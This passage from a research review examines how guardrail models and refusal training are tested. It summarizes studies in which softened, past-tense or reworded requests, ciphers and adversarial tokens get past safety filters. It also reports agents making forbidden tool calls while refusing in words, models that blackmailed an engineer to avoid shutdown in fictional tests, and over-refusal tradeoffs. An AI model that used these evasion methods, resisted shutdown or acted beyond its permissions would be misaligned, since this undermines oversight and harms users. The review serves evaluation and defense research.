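3. The other 718 to 728 catches must come from the 800 public harmful prompts, which gives a recall of 90 to 91 percent.

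Qwen3Guard's drop of 53 to 62 points is therefore real, but Llama Guard 3 8B's reported 26-point drop comes almost entirely from the change in the mix of harmful and benign prompts. Llama Guard caught 204 harmful prompts in all and classified 36 of the new prompts correctly, so it caught 26 to 36 of the new harmful ones. That is 19 to 27 percent, compared with 21 to 22 percent on the public set.

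The same steps work for six more guardrails. The recall figures are bounds derived from Young's percentages, not results that Young reports. A negative loss means that recall rose.

| Guardrail | Reported accuracy, public to new | Derived recall, public | Derived recall, new | Recall lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% to 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% | 53 to 62 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% to 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% | 31 to 40 |
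| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% to 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% | 22 to 31 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% to 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% | 18 to 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% to 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% | 3 to 12 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% to 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% | 0 to 9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% to 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% | −4 to 5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% to 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% | −6 to 3 |

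The table omits WildGuard, whose reported accuracies are inconsistent by about five prompts, and a community version of Llama Guard that caught under 5 percent of harmful prompts overall. The new set has only 135 harmful prompts, so each figure for it has a margin of error of about eight points from chance alone.

The recalculation also changes which guardrail looks best. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B has the smallest gap and, as Young's advice implies, probably catches more of the new harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard. But Granite Guardian 3.3 8B is the better product. It catches about as many of the new harmful prompts as the 3.2 version and far more of the public ones, and it is right on 88 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 66 percent for the 3.2 version.

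### What the new prompts ask for

The derived bounds solve the mixture problem, but the study has others. The dataset sizes listed by source total 1,545, not the stated 1,445, and the extra 100 are all harmless. The bounds use the stated totals, which fit Young's breakdown of errors by category.

The prompts in the two sets are also not paired. About 700 of the 800 public harmful prompts are jailbreaks, while most of the new ones are short requests that sound ordinary. Qwen3Guard's 90 percent therefore mostly measures how well it recognizes jailbreak texts. Llama Guard's low recall on the same texts is unsurprising, since Fomin found that it caught only 29 percent of jailbreaks.

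Young wrote the new prompts in styles expected to get past guardrails, and acknowledges that this may bias the result. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a kappa of 0.89 (1 would be perfect agreement, and 0 no better than chance). But annotators can agree that a prompt is harmful even if a guardrail's own policy allows it. One printed example, from a group that the study apparently counts as harmful, asks which household chemicals should never be mixed. Another comes from a customer who wants a late refund because of a death in the family. Most general harm policies would allow both, so a guardrail that lets them through may be working as designed.

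Qwen3Guard's third label, "controversial", may explain part of its drop. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, Qwen3Guard-8B caught 94.9 percent of 1,100 harmful requests when "controversial" counted as harmful, and 82.3 percent when it didn't. Young describes a parser that looks for "safe" and "unsafe". If that parser treated "controversial" as safe or unreadable, Qwen3Guard's measured recall would be too low, probably most so on borderline prompts.

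The 94.9 percent is also evidence against the simplest explanation, that Qwen3Guard works only on public benchmarks. Only about 40 percent of those requests came from existing datasets, and the rest were handwritten or synthetic. But the requests were unambiguous, unlike many of Young's.

Unreadable replies complicate the result for Granite Guardian 3.2 5B too. Young writes that it allowed only 12.5 percent of harmful prompts, but its reported recall is 49.9 percent. The other 38 percent presumably drew replies that the parser could not read and counted as errors. If so, a product that blocked requests after unreadable replies would have stopped 87.5 percent of the harmful prompts. Some of the odd replies were a more serious failure, in which the guardrail answered the prompt instead of classifying it. This happened in 11 percent of Granite Guardian's replies and 14 percent of Nemotron's.

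Young acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination caused the drops. It also can't isolate the effect of wording, because the two sets differ in many other ways.

### The same request, stated less openly

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, did isolate it. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks and prepared three versions of each: one that implies the aim, one that states it plainly, and one that states it bluntly. One version was the original, and the other two were generated. Two language models checked that the aim stayed the same, and two people confirmed it, though the people were less consistent in telling plain versions from blunt ones. Karne set each guardrail's threshold to flag 1 percent of 10,000 ordinary prompts and used that threshold for all three versions.

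| Guardrail | Implied | Plain | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 59% | 74% | 76% |

Every request in the table is harmful, so the figures measure recall and can't be distorted by a change in the mix of harmful and harmless requests. Qwen3Guard's recall is 59 points lower on implied wording than on blunt wording, about the same drop as in the recalculated figures from Young's study. Llama Guard 3 8B's recall drops by 79 points. Its result in Young's study was evidently flat because its recall was already low, not because it copes with new wording.

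A guardrail is right to allow an implied request if it is simply a milder request. To test whether it is, Karne sent all the versions to a chat model, Gemma-4-31B, which refused 344 of the requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer version. Two graders judged those answers as if the user had asked the original question. For 297 of the 344 requests, both rated at least one answer harmful, so the softer wording usually still obtained the harmful material. Llama Guard 3 let 321 of the 344 through, and even the best guardrail, gpt-oss-safeguard, let 153 through.

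Indirect wording makes harmful requests harder to detect for a guardrail that reads only the request, because a curious person might use the same words. Some loss of recall may be unavoidable at a 1 percent false positive rate. But the guardrails still passed more than a third of the 344 requests when their thresholds were loosened to allow a 10 percent false positive rate.

An experiment inside Qwen3Guard suggests that the guardrail uses bluntness itself as a shortcut for detecting harm. Karne measured the average difference between the guardrail's activations on blunt and implied versions of requests, then added that difference while the guardrail read the implied versions. Among the implied requests that the chat model had answered, the share flagged rose from 26 to 100 percent, with no change to the text. Adding a difference computed only from harmless requests had nearly the same effect,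 so most of the increase can't have come from extra information about harm.

Monitors that read the chat model's activations did no better. A linear probe flagged 94 percent of blunt requests and 43 percent of implied ones. Mishra and colleagues tested Latent Guard, an activation monitor, on their reworded requests in 15 chat models. In every model, it ranked the requests by harm less accurately than a classifier that uses only single words and two-word phrases.

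Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, found a similar weakness with pairs written entirely by people. They tested 13 guardrails, and one general-purpose Mistral model with two prompts, on 100 plainly harmful requests and on versions reworded with euphemisms and hints. They reworded the requests by hand because automatic methods often changed the meaning. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 1 of the originals and 32 of the reworded requests. ShieldGemma 9B went from 28 misses to 49, and Granite Guardian 3 8B from none to 7.

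### Testing harmless requests in the same disguise

Other results in the same study suggest caution in treating Granite Guardian's small loss as a clear success. Bassani and Sanchez also altered the spelling of the 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. This table compares two guardrails on three of the changes.

| Change to the text | Granite Guardian 3 8B: harmful missed | Granite Guardian 3 8B: harmless flagged | Llama Guard 3 8B: harmful missed | Llama Guard 3 8B: harmless flagged |
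|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| One wrong letter per keyword | 1% | 27% | 13% | 2% |
| Disguised spelling | 0% | 92% | 10% | 21% |
| Simple cipher | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Typing errors and disguised spelling get few harmful requests past Granite Guardian, but it also flags nearly all harmless requests written the same way, so it is mostly detecting the disguise. Llama Guard misses more harmful requests but wrongly flags far fewer harmless ones with typing errors. Neither model can decode the cipher, and both pass everything written in it. The control set of harmless requests contains no hints or euphemisms, so the study can't show whether Granite Guardian recognizes the harmful meaning of hints or just flags unusual phrasing.

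Bassani and Sanchez also rewrote the text of a published jailbreak template while keeping its logic. When an attacker could choose the best of five variants, ShieldGemma 9B missed 33 percent of harmful requests with the original template and 80 percent with the new text. The miss rate rose from 0 to 29 percent for Granite Guardian 3 8B and from 0 to 98 percent for its 2-billion-parameter version. They conclude that these models may have seen the template, or something like it, in training. That seems likely, since the logic of the attack stayed the same.

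A different experiment used an automated search to find short strings that mislead a particular guardrail. Adding a single token (a word or fragment of a word) misled the guardrail 44.5 percent of the time on average. This attack is much stronger than rewording because the search adapts to the guardrail.

Bassani and Sanchez warn that good scores in their study do not show general robustness. Their 100 requests are plainly harmful, so failing on them reveals a real weakness, but a guardrail that passes may still fail on subtler requests.

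### Training guardrails on several wordings

Reworded pairs can also serve as training data. When Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on all three versions of each harmful request, the guardrail's recall on held-out requests that the chat model answers rose from 24 to 98 percent. Fine-tuning on the same data without the rewordings raised recall to only 42 percent. But the guardrail trained with the rewordings also flagged more harmless text.

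Adding harmless requests in the same three styles removed the false positives on indirect phrasing. A more common remedy, adding harmless requests that only sound dangerous, undid all the gains on unseen benchmarks. According to Karne, those examples taught the guardrail to discount indirect phrasing. The final recipe had a recall of 89 percent.

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) trained guardrails to give paraphrases the same score. They paraphrased a chat model's answers rather than users' requests, and counted an answer as flipped if any paraphrase changed the verdict. Across six guardrails, between 36 and 75 percent of the answers confidently rated unsafe flipped. However, round rates such as 50, 60 and 75 percent suggest that very few answers were in that group. The same small language model wrote the paraphrases and checked that the meaning was unchanged, which is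 weaker evidence than human labels.

Training guardrails to score all paraphrases near their average often gave the fewest flips, but it pushed scores toward "safe" and lowered accuracy on a standard benchmark. A guardrail that always gives the same verdict never flips, so evaluators need to measure accuracy as well as consistency. Training toward a more cautious target, which leaned toward the less safe scores in most cases, cut the average flip rate of Llama Guard 3 8B from 45 to 25 percent and raised its accuracy by two points.

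### General models as detectors

If guardrails depend so heavily on familiar wording, a general-purpose model might detect misuse better. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested this idea in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* using BELLS, the predecessor of BELLS-O. In early 2025 they asked models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to label each prompt as harmful or benign, and compared them with five specialized detectors. Half of the score is for avoiding false positives, a quarter for catching direct harmful requests, and a quarter for catching jailbreaks. GPT-4 scored 0.93, and the best specialized detector, NVIDIA's NeMo, scored 0.82.

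The detailed results are consistent with guardrails having learned particular wording. LLM Guard caught about 80 percent of harmful requests in jailbreak form but almost none of the direct ones. (The summary table appears to have the jailbreak and direct columns swapped, judging by the separate breakdown by harm category.) But LLM Guard, like Prompt Guard, looks for attacks on a model's instructions, so half of its detection score comes from direct requests, which it was not designed to catch. NeMo was itself a general model, GPT-3.5, with a sophisticated prompt. GPT-4 also had an advantage because it had helped label the data, as the researchers acknowledge.

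Llama Guard 4 is a fairer comparison on direct requests. Averaged over the 11 harm categories, it caught about 63 percent of them, and GPT-4 caught about 85 percent. On requests for expert advice, though, Llama Guard caught 47 percent and no general model caught more than 30 percent, which looks more like a difference in policy than in ability.

Results on the newer benchmark, which covers 33 systems, are more mixed. Waibl and colleagues found no significant difference between the best specialized guardrails and the best general models in detecting harmful requests in ordinary wording, and the specialized ones were faster. General models did better on jailbreaks, mainly because they could distinguish harmless requests in jailbreak form from harmful ones. The typical dedicated detector wrongly flagged about 50 percent of those harmless requests, compared with about 14 percent for the typical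 general model. Two dedicated detectors led on prompt injection, but the general models had been prompted to check for harm, not injection.

The jailbreak result doesn't extend to guardrails such as Qwen3Guard, because the researchers tested each specialized system only on its main task. On jailbreaks, they compared the general models with five dedicated attack detectors.

A model may also answer a request that it recognizes as harmful. Mariaccia and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30 percent of the prompts that it classified as harmful when asked about them separately, and Mistral Large answered more than half.

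## Testing whether refusal training carries over to other kinds of request

Refusal training is supposed to make a model decline any request it recognizes as harmful, whatever its form. Developers can't put every form in the training data, so they rely on the model to generalize from a few examples of each harm. If nearly all the examples are direct instructions typed into a chat window, the model can fit them equally well by learning to refuse all harmful requests or only those that resemble the examples. A benchmark of similar instructions can't show which rule the model learned.

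To test whether refusal training carries over, a tester changes one feature of a request but keeps its aim. The feature might be the grammar, the tone, the setting, or whether the model replies in text or acts through software tools. The paired design from guardrail testing still works, but the result is harder to measure because someone has to judge the model's answer, whereas a guardrail returns a label. The model may also refuse on one try and comply on the next. Changing the form of a request can also change what a good answer is. A general historical reply may be appropriate for a question about how people once committed a crime, so the tester has to check whether the answer would serve the original aim.

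### Requests in the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, took 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each as a question about the past. They allowed up to 20 rewrites per request and counted the attack as successful if any rewrite drew an answer that GPT-4, the judge, labeled harmful. They then repeated the test in the future tense. The table shows attack success rates.

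| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Past tense, second judge | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |

Part of the jump comes from the number of tries. A single past-tense rewrite succeeded on GPT-4o 57 percent of the time, which is a fairer comparison with the 1 percent for direct requests. Repetition can't explain the rest, because 20 independent tries with a 1 percent chance each would produce at least one success only about 18 percent of the time.

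The future-tense rewrites are a useful control because they were made with the same model and the same number of tries. They were less effective than the past-tense rewrites on every model in the table, so the past tense itself seems to matter. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that harmful requests about future or hypothetical events may be more common in the training data than those about the past, or that the models may treat questions about history as harmless. Their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

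The true rate of harmful answers is less certain. The second judge, Llama 3 70B, gave lower figures throughout. The researchers also tested OpenAI's early reasoning models, and GPT-4 put the success rate on o1-preview at 78 percent. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers note that many of the answers were less useful to an attacker, such as general information on how to write an article instead of the article itself.

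The o1 models came with filters that screened requests before the model answered. These blocked 78 percent of the direct requests on average but only 27 percent of the past-tense ones, so changing the tense weakened the filters as well as the refusal training.

### What the repair fixed

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to fix this weakness in GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it to refuse 394 past-tense versions of half the requests. They tested it on the other half. They mixed these refusals with ordinary conversations in different proportions and measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about the same topics.

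| Share of refusals in the added training data | Attack success, past tense | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The repair worked on requests that were not in the added data, so the model had learned more than a list of forbidden questions. With only 50 test requests, though, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent. The researchers also tested the repaired model only on direct and past-tense requests, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the past-tense versions for both training and testing. The experiment therefore shows that developers can close a gap they know about, but not whether the model would now refuse the same requests in the future tense or in a softer tone.

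The over-refusal figures have a similar gap. The harmless requests apparently did not include questions about the past, which a model would wrongly refuse if it had simply learned to associate the past tense with harm.

Comparison with an older attack suggests that protection can be narrow. The older attack adds strings of characters, found by automated search, to a harmful request. According to the Llama judge, it succeeded on 47 percent of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1 percent with GPT-4o. Past-tense rewording succeeded on 47 percent with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65 percent with GPT-4o, so the newer model was more vulnerable to it despite resisting the older attack much better.

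### Tense in newer models

Models from late 2025 still had the weakness. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) wrote 60 requests about harms common in West Africa, such as advance-fee fraud and homemade guns, and put each into several tenses in English and Hausa. The table shows the share of safe responses in both languages combined, with one response per prompt.

| Model | Present tense | Past tense | Future tense |
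|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45.8% | 15.8% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.0% | 12.5% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.2% | 18.3% | 66.7% |
| Average | 40.0% | 15.6% | 57.2% |

The order of the tenses is the same for all three models, but the low starting point makes the results harder to interpret. The models gave unsafe answers to 60 percent of the present-tense requests, whereas the 2024 models refused nearly all direct requests. Some of the harms are mild, such as cheating in an exam, and the developers' policies may permit a general answer about them, so part of the measured failure may reflect a difference in policy. GPT-5.1 in English is the clearest case because it started higher, at 61.7 percent safe, and still fell to 16.7 percent in the past tense.

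The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with human experts on 234 of 270 sampled responses. In 26 of the 36 disagreements, it rated an answer safe that the experts considered harmful, so the true safety rates may be lower still. But the experts also used the study's definition of harm, so their agreement with the judge doesn't show whether a history question about exam cheating should be refused.

*LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) includes past-tense requests as a comparison and reports success rates of 45 percent on GPT-5, 61 percent on o3 and 73 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge saw only the answer and counted it as a success if it contained any information that someone could plausibly misuse. This loose standard counts especially against models such as GPT-5, which OpenAI trained to give safe, general answers instead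 of bare refusals. The comparison has no direct-request baseline, so it shows that past-tense requests often get an answer but not how much the tense contributes.

Neither study covers models released in 2026. A deployer would need to rerun the test on a current model, with harmless questions about the past as a control.

### Benchmarks full of alarming words

Changing the tense of a request is a small variation that test writers happened not to think of. Tone may be a larger problem, because the most common benchmarks hardly vary it. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, examined two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, and found that the requests rely heavily on words that make the harm explicit, including phrases about stealing data or not getting caught.

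The requests are also repetitive, especially AdvBench's. Golchin and Wetter used an embedding model to compare the requests and found that over 45 percent of AdvBench's 520 items are near-identical to another item at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At 0.85, only about 11 percent are unique, compared with nearly 94 percent of a same-sized sample of school math problems. HarmBench is much less repetitive, with 16 percent of its items duplicated at 0.85.

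After merging duplicates at a threshold of 0.90, the researchers had 207 of AdvBench's 520 requests left. If near copies always get the same response, the margin of error for a score on the full benchmark is at least 1.6 times as wide as it would be with 520 independent requests (√(520/207) ≈ 1.6). A model that handles one common request well also gets credit for each near copy of it.

Golchin and Wetter then had GPT-5.1 rewrite each request without the alarming words. The table shows attack success rates for four of the ten models they tested, with one rewrite per request.

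| Model | AdvBench, original | AdvBench, reworded | HarmBench, original | HarmBench, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.93% | 82.61% | 11.00% | 78.50% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.42% | 79.71% | 8.50% | 70.50% |
| Grok 4 | 17.87% | 90.82% | 36.00% | 80.00% |
| GPT-4o | 0.00% | 81.18% | 0.50% | 89.00% |
| Mean of all ten | 3.86% | 87.54% | 10.55% | 79.10% |

On a third benchmark, StrongREJECT, which the researchers had not used to develop the rewriting, the mean attack success rate rose from 3.54 to 88.06 percent. The original scores also poorly predicted which models would best resist the reworded requests. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest attack success rate on the original HarmBench, at 0.5 percent, but the two highest on the reworded version.

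These figures depend on whether the reworded requests kept the original harmful aim, and the evidence for that is indirect because no one checked the requests separately. The judge received a description of the original aim and had to decide whether each answer served it, how unsafe the answer was, and whether its details would be usable in the real world. If a rewrite had lost the harmful aim, the judge was supposed to rate the answer as safer. That rule is sensible, but GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the answers, so a rewrite that wrongly seemed faithful when it was written might also seem faithful to the judge, for the same reasons.

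On a sample of 100 answers, the judge agreed with the majority view of three human experts on 90 percent of the safety verdicts and 94 percent of the practicality verdicts. These rates are weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy than they seem. In the main results, the judge called roughly 80 to 90 percent of answers to reworded requests unsafe. If the experts found a similar share unsafe in the sample, a judge that called everything unsafe would have agreed with them nearly as often. The experts also agreed with one another on only 77 percent of the practicality verdicts, which suggests that it is often unclear whether an answer would help anyone do harm.

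The two sets of requests also had different scoring rules. An answer to an original request counted as a success if it was unsafe, while an answer to a reworded request also had to be practical. This difference can't explain much of the rise, because the models refused most of the original requests and a refusal doesn't count as a success under either rule.

Karne's study of implied requests, in which people did confirm that the aim stayed the same, gives a more cautious estimate. Softer wording turned a refusal into a harmful answer for 46 percent of all the requests. Karne tested a single newer model with different requests, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the effect is clearly real and may be smaller than Golchin and Wetter's averages.

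Golchin and Wetter conclude that the benchmarks misrepresent real attackers because real attackers rarely state their intentions so openly. This is plausible for skilled attackers, but the study compares the benchmarks with math problems, not with messages from real attackers. Some people will ask bluntly for harmful help, and AdvBench and HarmBench can still test whether a model refuses them, as it should. But a low attack success rate on these benchmarks isn't evidence that the model will refuse a request phrased with any care.

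### Refusals in chat and actions through tools

A model that acts as an agent can search records, send messages or move money by calling software tools. It can therefore do harm without writing anything harmful, and a refusal in words may not prevent that harm.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models in simulated workplaces such as a bank and a drug company. They used fixed rules, not a judge, to determine whether each tool call was forbidden. Under ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80 percent of the harmful scenarios, and the other five models made none in 21 to 33 percent. Sometimes a model refused in its final message after making a forbidden call. When the instructions encouraged tool use, this happened in 79 percent of GPT-5.2's refusals (211 of 266) and 7 percent of Claude's.

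A tester who read only the final messages would have counted all of those as safe. But some may be less alarming than they sound. The final message comes after the tool calls, so a model may have looked up a record, identified it as confidential and declined to pass it on. The lookup is still a violation in a hospital or a bank, but it is a different failure from sending the record to a stranger. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes unsafe advice, blocked attempts to act, and actions that change something. Reporting these separately would make results like GPT-5.2's easier to interpret.

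Claude's lead over the other models also doesn't show that it is better at choosing between permitted and forbidden tool calls. It made no calls in 74 percent of the scenarios, so it couldn't have made a forbidden one in those. In scenarios with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24 percent of the time. Making no calls may still be the right response to a harmful request.

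A reminder to check authorization before each call raised GPT-5.2's rate of safe scenarios from 31 to 73 percent and Claude's from 80 to 95 percent. The rules flagged 3.8 percent of legitimate tasks, mostly because of DeepSeek V3.2, but these were too few to explain the main results.

Cartagena and Teixeira measured words and actions in the same run, so their results don't show what the models would have done in an ordinary chat. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared how five open models behaved in chat and as agents. They wrote 384 harmful requests in matching versions, one for chat without tools and others for an agent with tools. Their main measure is the share of requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call in the agent version. The last column of the table, derived from their other figures, gives the same share for requests the model did not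 refuse in chat.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

For Qwen3, a refusal in chat hardly predicts what the agent will do, but for Llama it halves the chance of an unsafe call. Command R's figures are low mostly because it rarely used tools. It made a call for only 11 percent of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

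A safety reminder in the instructions again reduced unsafe calls. Among requests refused in chat, the rate fell from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma but only from 63 to 39 percent for Qwen3.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge one important confound in the comparison. Only the agent versions name specific tools, so the wording changes along with the ability to act. The wording alone might be enough to get past a refusal, as putting requests in the past tense was. A tester could separate the two effects by also running the chat wording with tools available and the tool wording without them.

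The researchers also looked for the cause inside the models. They took the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless chat requests and measured how strongly this "refusal direction" was present. It was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models, and weaker values predicted unsafe calls in all five, with AUCs between 0.76 and 0.86. But restoring it to its chat level prevented only 13 to 34 percent of unsafe calls in four models. In the fifth, Gemma, this prevented 90 percent, almost entirely by stopping the model from calling tools. The weaker refusal direction therefore seems to be at most part of the explanation.

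*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that refusal training is the wrong method for agents. A harmful text is harmful in itself, but whether a bank transfer is harmful depends on what the user has authorized, and the model may not be given that information. The paper therefore recommends giving agents as few permissions as possible and enforcing the limits outside the model. Cartagena and Teixeira's results partly support this. When their software blocked forbidden calls, less private data appeared in the models' answers, although the models attempted such calls about as often as before. That is a good reason to have external limits, but it doesn't show that training is useless, since many harmful requests to agents are recognizable from the text, and the models in both studies had refused plenty of them.

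### Training on similar cases or on reasons

Anthropic has published some evidence on how to make safety training carry over to agents. In tests in 2025, AI models from several companies, acting as agents in fictional scenarios, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Here the model itself misbehaves, rather than a user, but the training problem is similar. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, largely attribute Claude 4's failures to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools.

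Researchers tried several kinds of additional training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, with good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with good behavior and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
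| The same, with more cases | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, a user has a dilemma and the model only discusses it, which is quite unlike the test. Training on this data still matched the best result from training on test-like cases, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. On a separate automated audit covering many other kinds of misconduct, the model trained on advice had the best overall score, while training on test-like cases brought no comparable improvement. Someone who looked only at the original test would have rated the two approaches about equally.

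The same pattern appeared in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases similar to the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such cases. The two models differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment.

Between the first and last kinds of training data, the cases became less like the test and the answers gave better reasons. The reasons seem to matter a great deal. Adding them to the test-like cases reduced misconduct from 15 to about 3 percent. The last step in making the advice data was to have Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, misconduct was 19 percent, hardly better than with no additional training, so an unfamiliar setting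 evidently wasn't enough on its own.

Training on general documents also helped. In one experiment, documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that such documents can change what a model learns from later training. Two models with identical later training adopted different values, depending on which statement of principles their earlier training documents had described.

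Kutasov and colleagues made a simpler change to ordinary chat exercises in refusing harmful requests. They added descriptions of tools and more varied background instructions, but the user's request stayed the same and the tools were never needed. With these changes, the model improved somewhat faster on the agent scenarios. This suggests that the mere presence of tools can be enough to take a model outside the conditions in which it learned to behave well.

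These results are limited because Anthropic tested its own models with its own audits, mostly on small and medium-sized versions of Claude. The researchers also tried many versions of the training data while checking results on the same three scenarios, so some of the lowest scores may be partly due to selecting the versions that did best on them. The separate audit is valuable for that reason, although it too covers only the failures its designers thought to include.

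### The cost in harmless requests

A model can always improve its refusal score by refusing more, but it then refuses more harmless requests too, as the repaired GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Gupta and colleagues likewise found that, in Mistral and Llama agents, strengthening the refusal direction enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87 to 90 percent of the harmless ones.

The opposite can happen too, and a single benchmark will miss it. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) wanted models to refuse more supportively when people ask about suicide, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons or violence. They wrote 14 example replies based on methods from psychology, matched them to 8,019 harmful prompts, and used most of the pairs to fine-tune Qwen 3.5 27B. They also tested the original model with detailed instructions to respond in the same style.

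The researchers used two refusal benchmarks. SORRY-Bench has 440 harmful requests in 44 categories. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe, plus 200 unsafe prompts with similar wording. The researchers checked for contamination and found 37 of the SORRY-Bench requests in the fine-tuning data, because both drew on public safety datasets. They removed those requests and all their reworded versions from the test.

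| Version of Qwen 3.5 27B | Complied with harmful requests, SORRY-Bench | Refused unsafe prompts, XSTest | Refused safe prompts, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.1% | 59.0% | 13.2% |
| With detailed instructions | 13.6% | 78.5% | 24.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 0.0% | 17.0% | 3.6% |

The fine-tuned model looks perfect on SORRY-Bench, complying with none of the requests, either in their original form or in 19 others, including translations and persuasive appeals. But it refused only 17 percent of the unsafe prompts on XSTest, far fewer than before fine-tuning. Only a second benchmark from a different source revealed the problem. Removing the contaminated items was necessary, but neither that nor rewording the requests revealed it.

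Barmina and colleagues' explanation is that the model learned to refuse only within its five training topics. This explanation is incomplete, because SORRY-Bench also includes many topics outside those five. The benchmarks used different judges, which may have contributed to the difference in results. A supportive reply that never explicitly refuses could count as a refusal for one judge and as compliance for the other. Reading a sample of the replies that XSTest's judge marked as compliant would help show whether this happened.

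The detailed instructions had the more familiar drawback of increasing refusals of safe prompts, by 10.8 percentage points, while refusals of unsafe prompts rose by 19.5 points. The gap between the two refusal rates grew from 46 to 55 points, so the model probably became a little better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones as well as more cautious. After fine-tuning, the gap was only 13 points. XSTest's safe prompts are deliberately tricky, so refusing 24 percent of them doesn't mean the model would refuse a quarter of ordinary users' requests.

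Counting refusals also misses some of the side effects of fine-tuning. In the researchers' own test, the fine-tuned model refused every harmful prompt, but its replies became less relevant. It sometimes treated a factual question as a personal crisis, or answered a victim as if they were planning the crime. A benchmark that checks only whether the model complied would score those replies as successes.

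## Testing on newer threats: what malware detection learned

Developers train a guardrail on requests that people have already written, but it has to screen requests written later. None of the tests described so far measures directly how well it does this. Leaving a dataset out of training changes the source of the test requests, and rewording changes their form, but the requests may still be older than the training data. Malware researchers have studied the effect of time for longer and found that ignoring it can make a mediocre detector look excellent.

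### How a random split gives away the future

Antivirus products combine several methods. A *signature* is a pattern from a known malicious file, so it catches copies of that file but can miss a modified version. A machine-learning detector learns from labeled files which features are more common in malware, such as the permissions a phone app requests. It can flag a file no one has seen before if it shares enough features with earlier malware.

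Researchers have often tested these detectors on random splits of the data, which is a problem because malware comes in families of closely related programs. Suppose a family first appears in June 2016 and has 100 variants. In ten-fold cross-validation, about 90 of them are in the training data when the other ten are tested, so the detector only has to recognize close relatives. A detector in real use that was trained at the end of 2014 would have had none of the 100 in its training data.

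In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured the effect using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. The apps came from AndroZoo, a public archive that records a date for each one. The researchers labeled them with VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus products. An app counted as harmless if no product flagged it and malicious if at least four did. About 10 percent of the apps were malicious, roughly in line with estimates for Android at the time.

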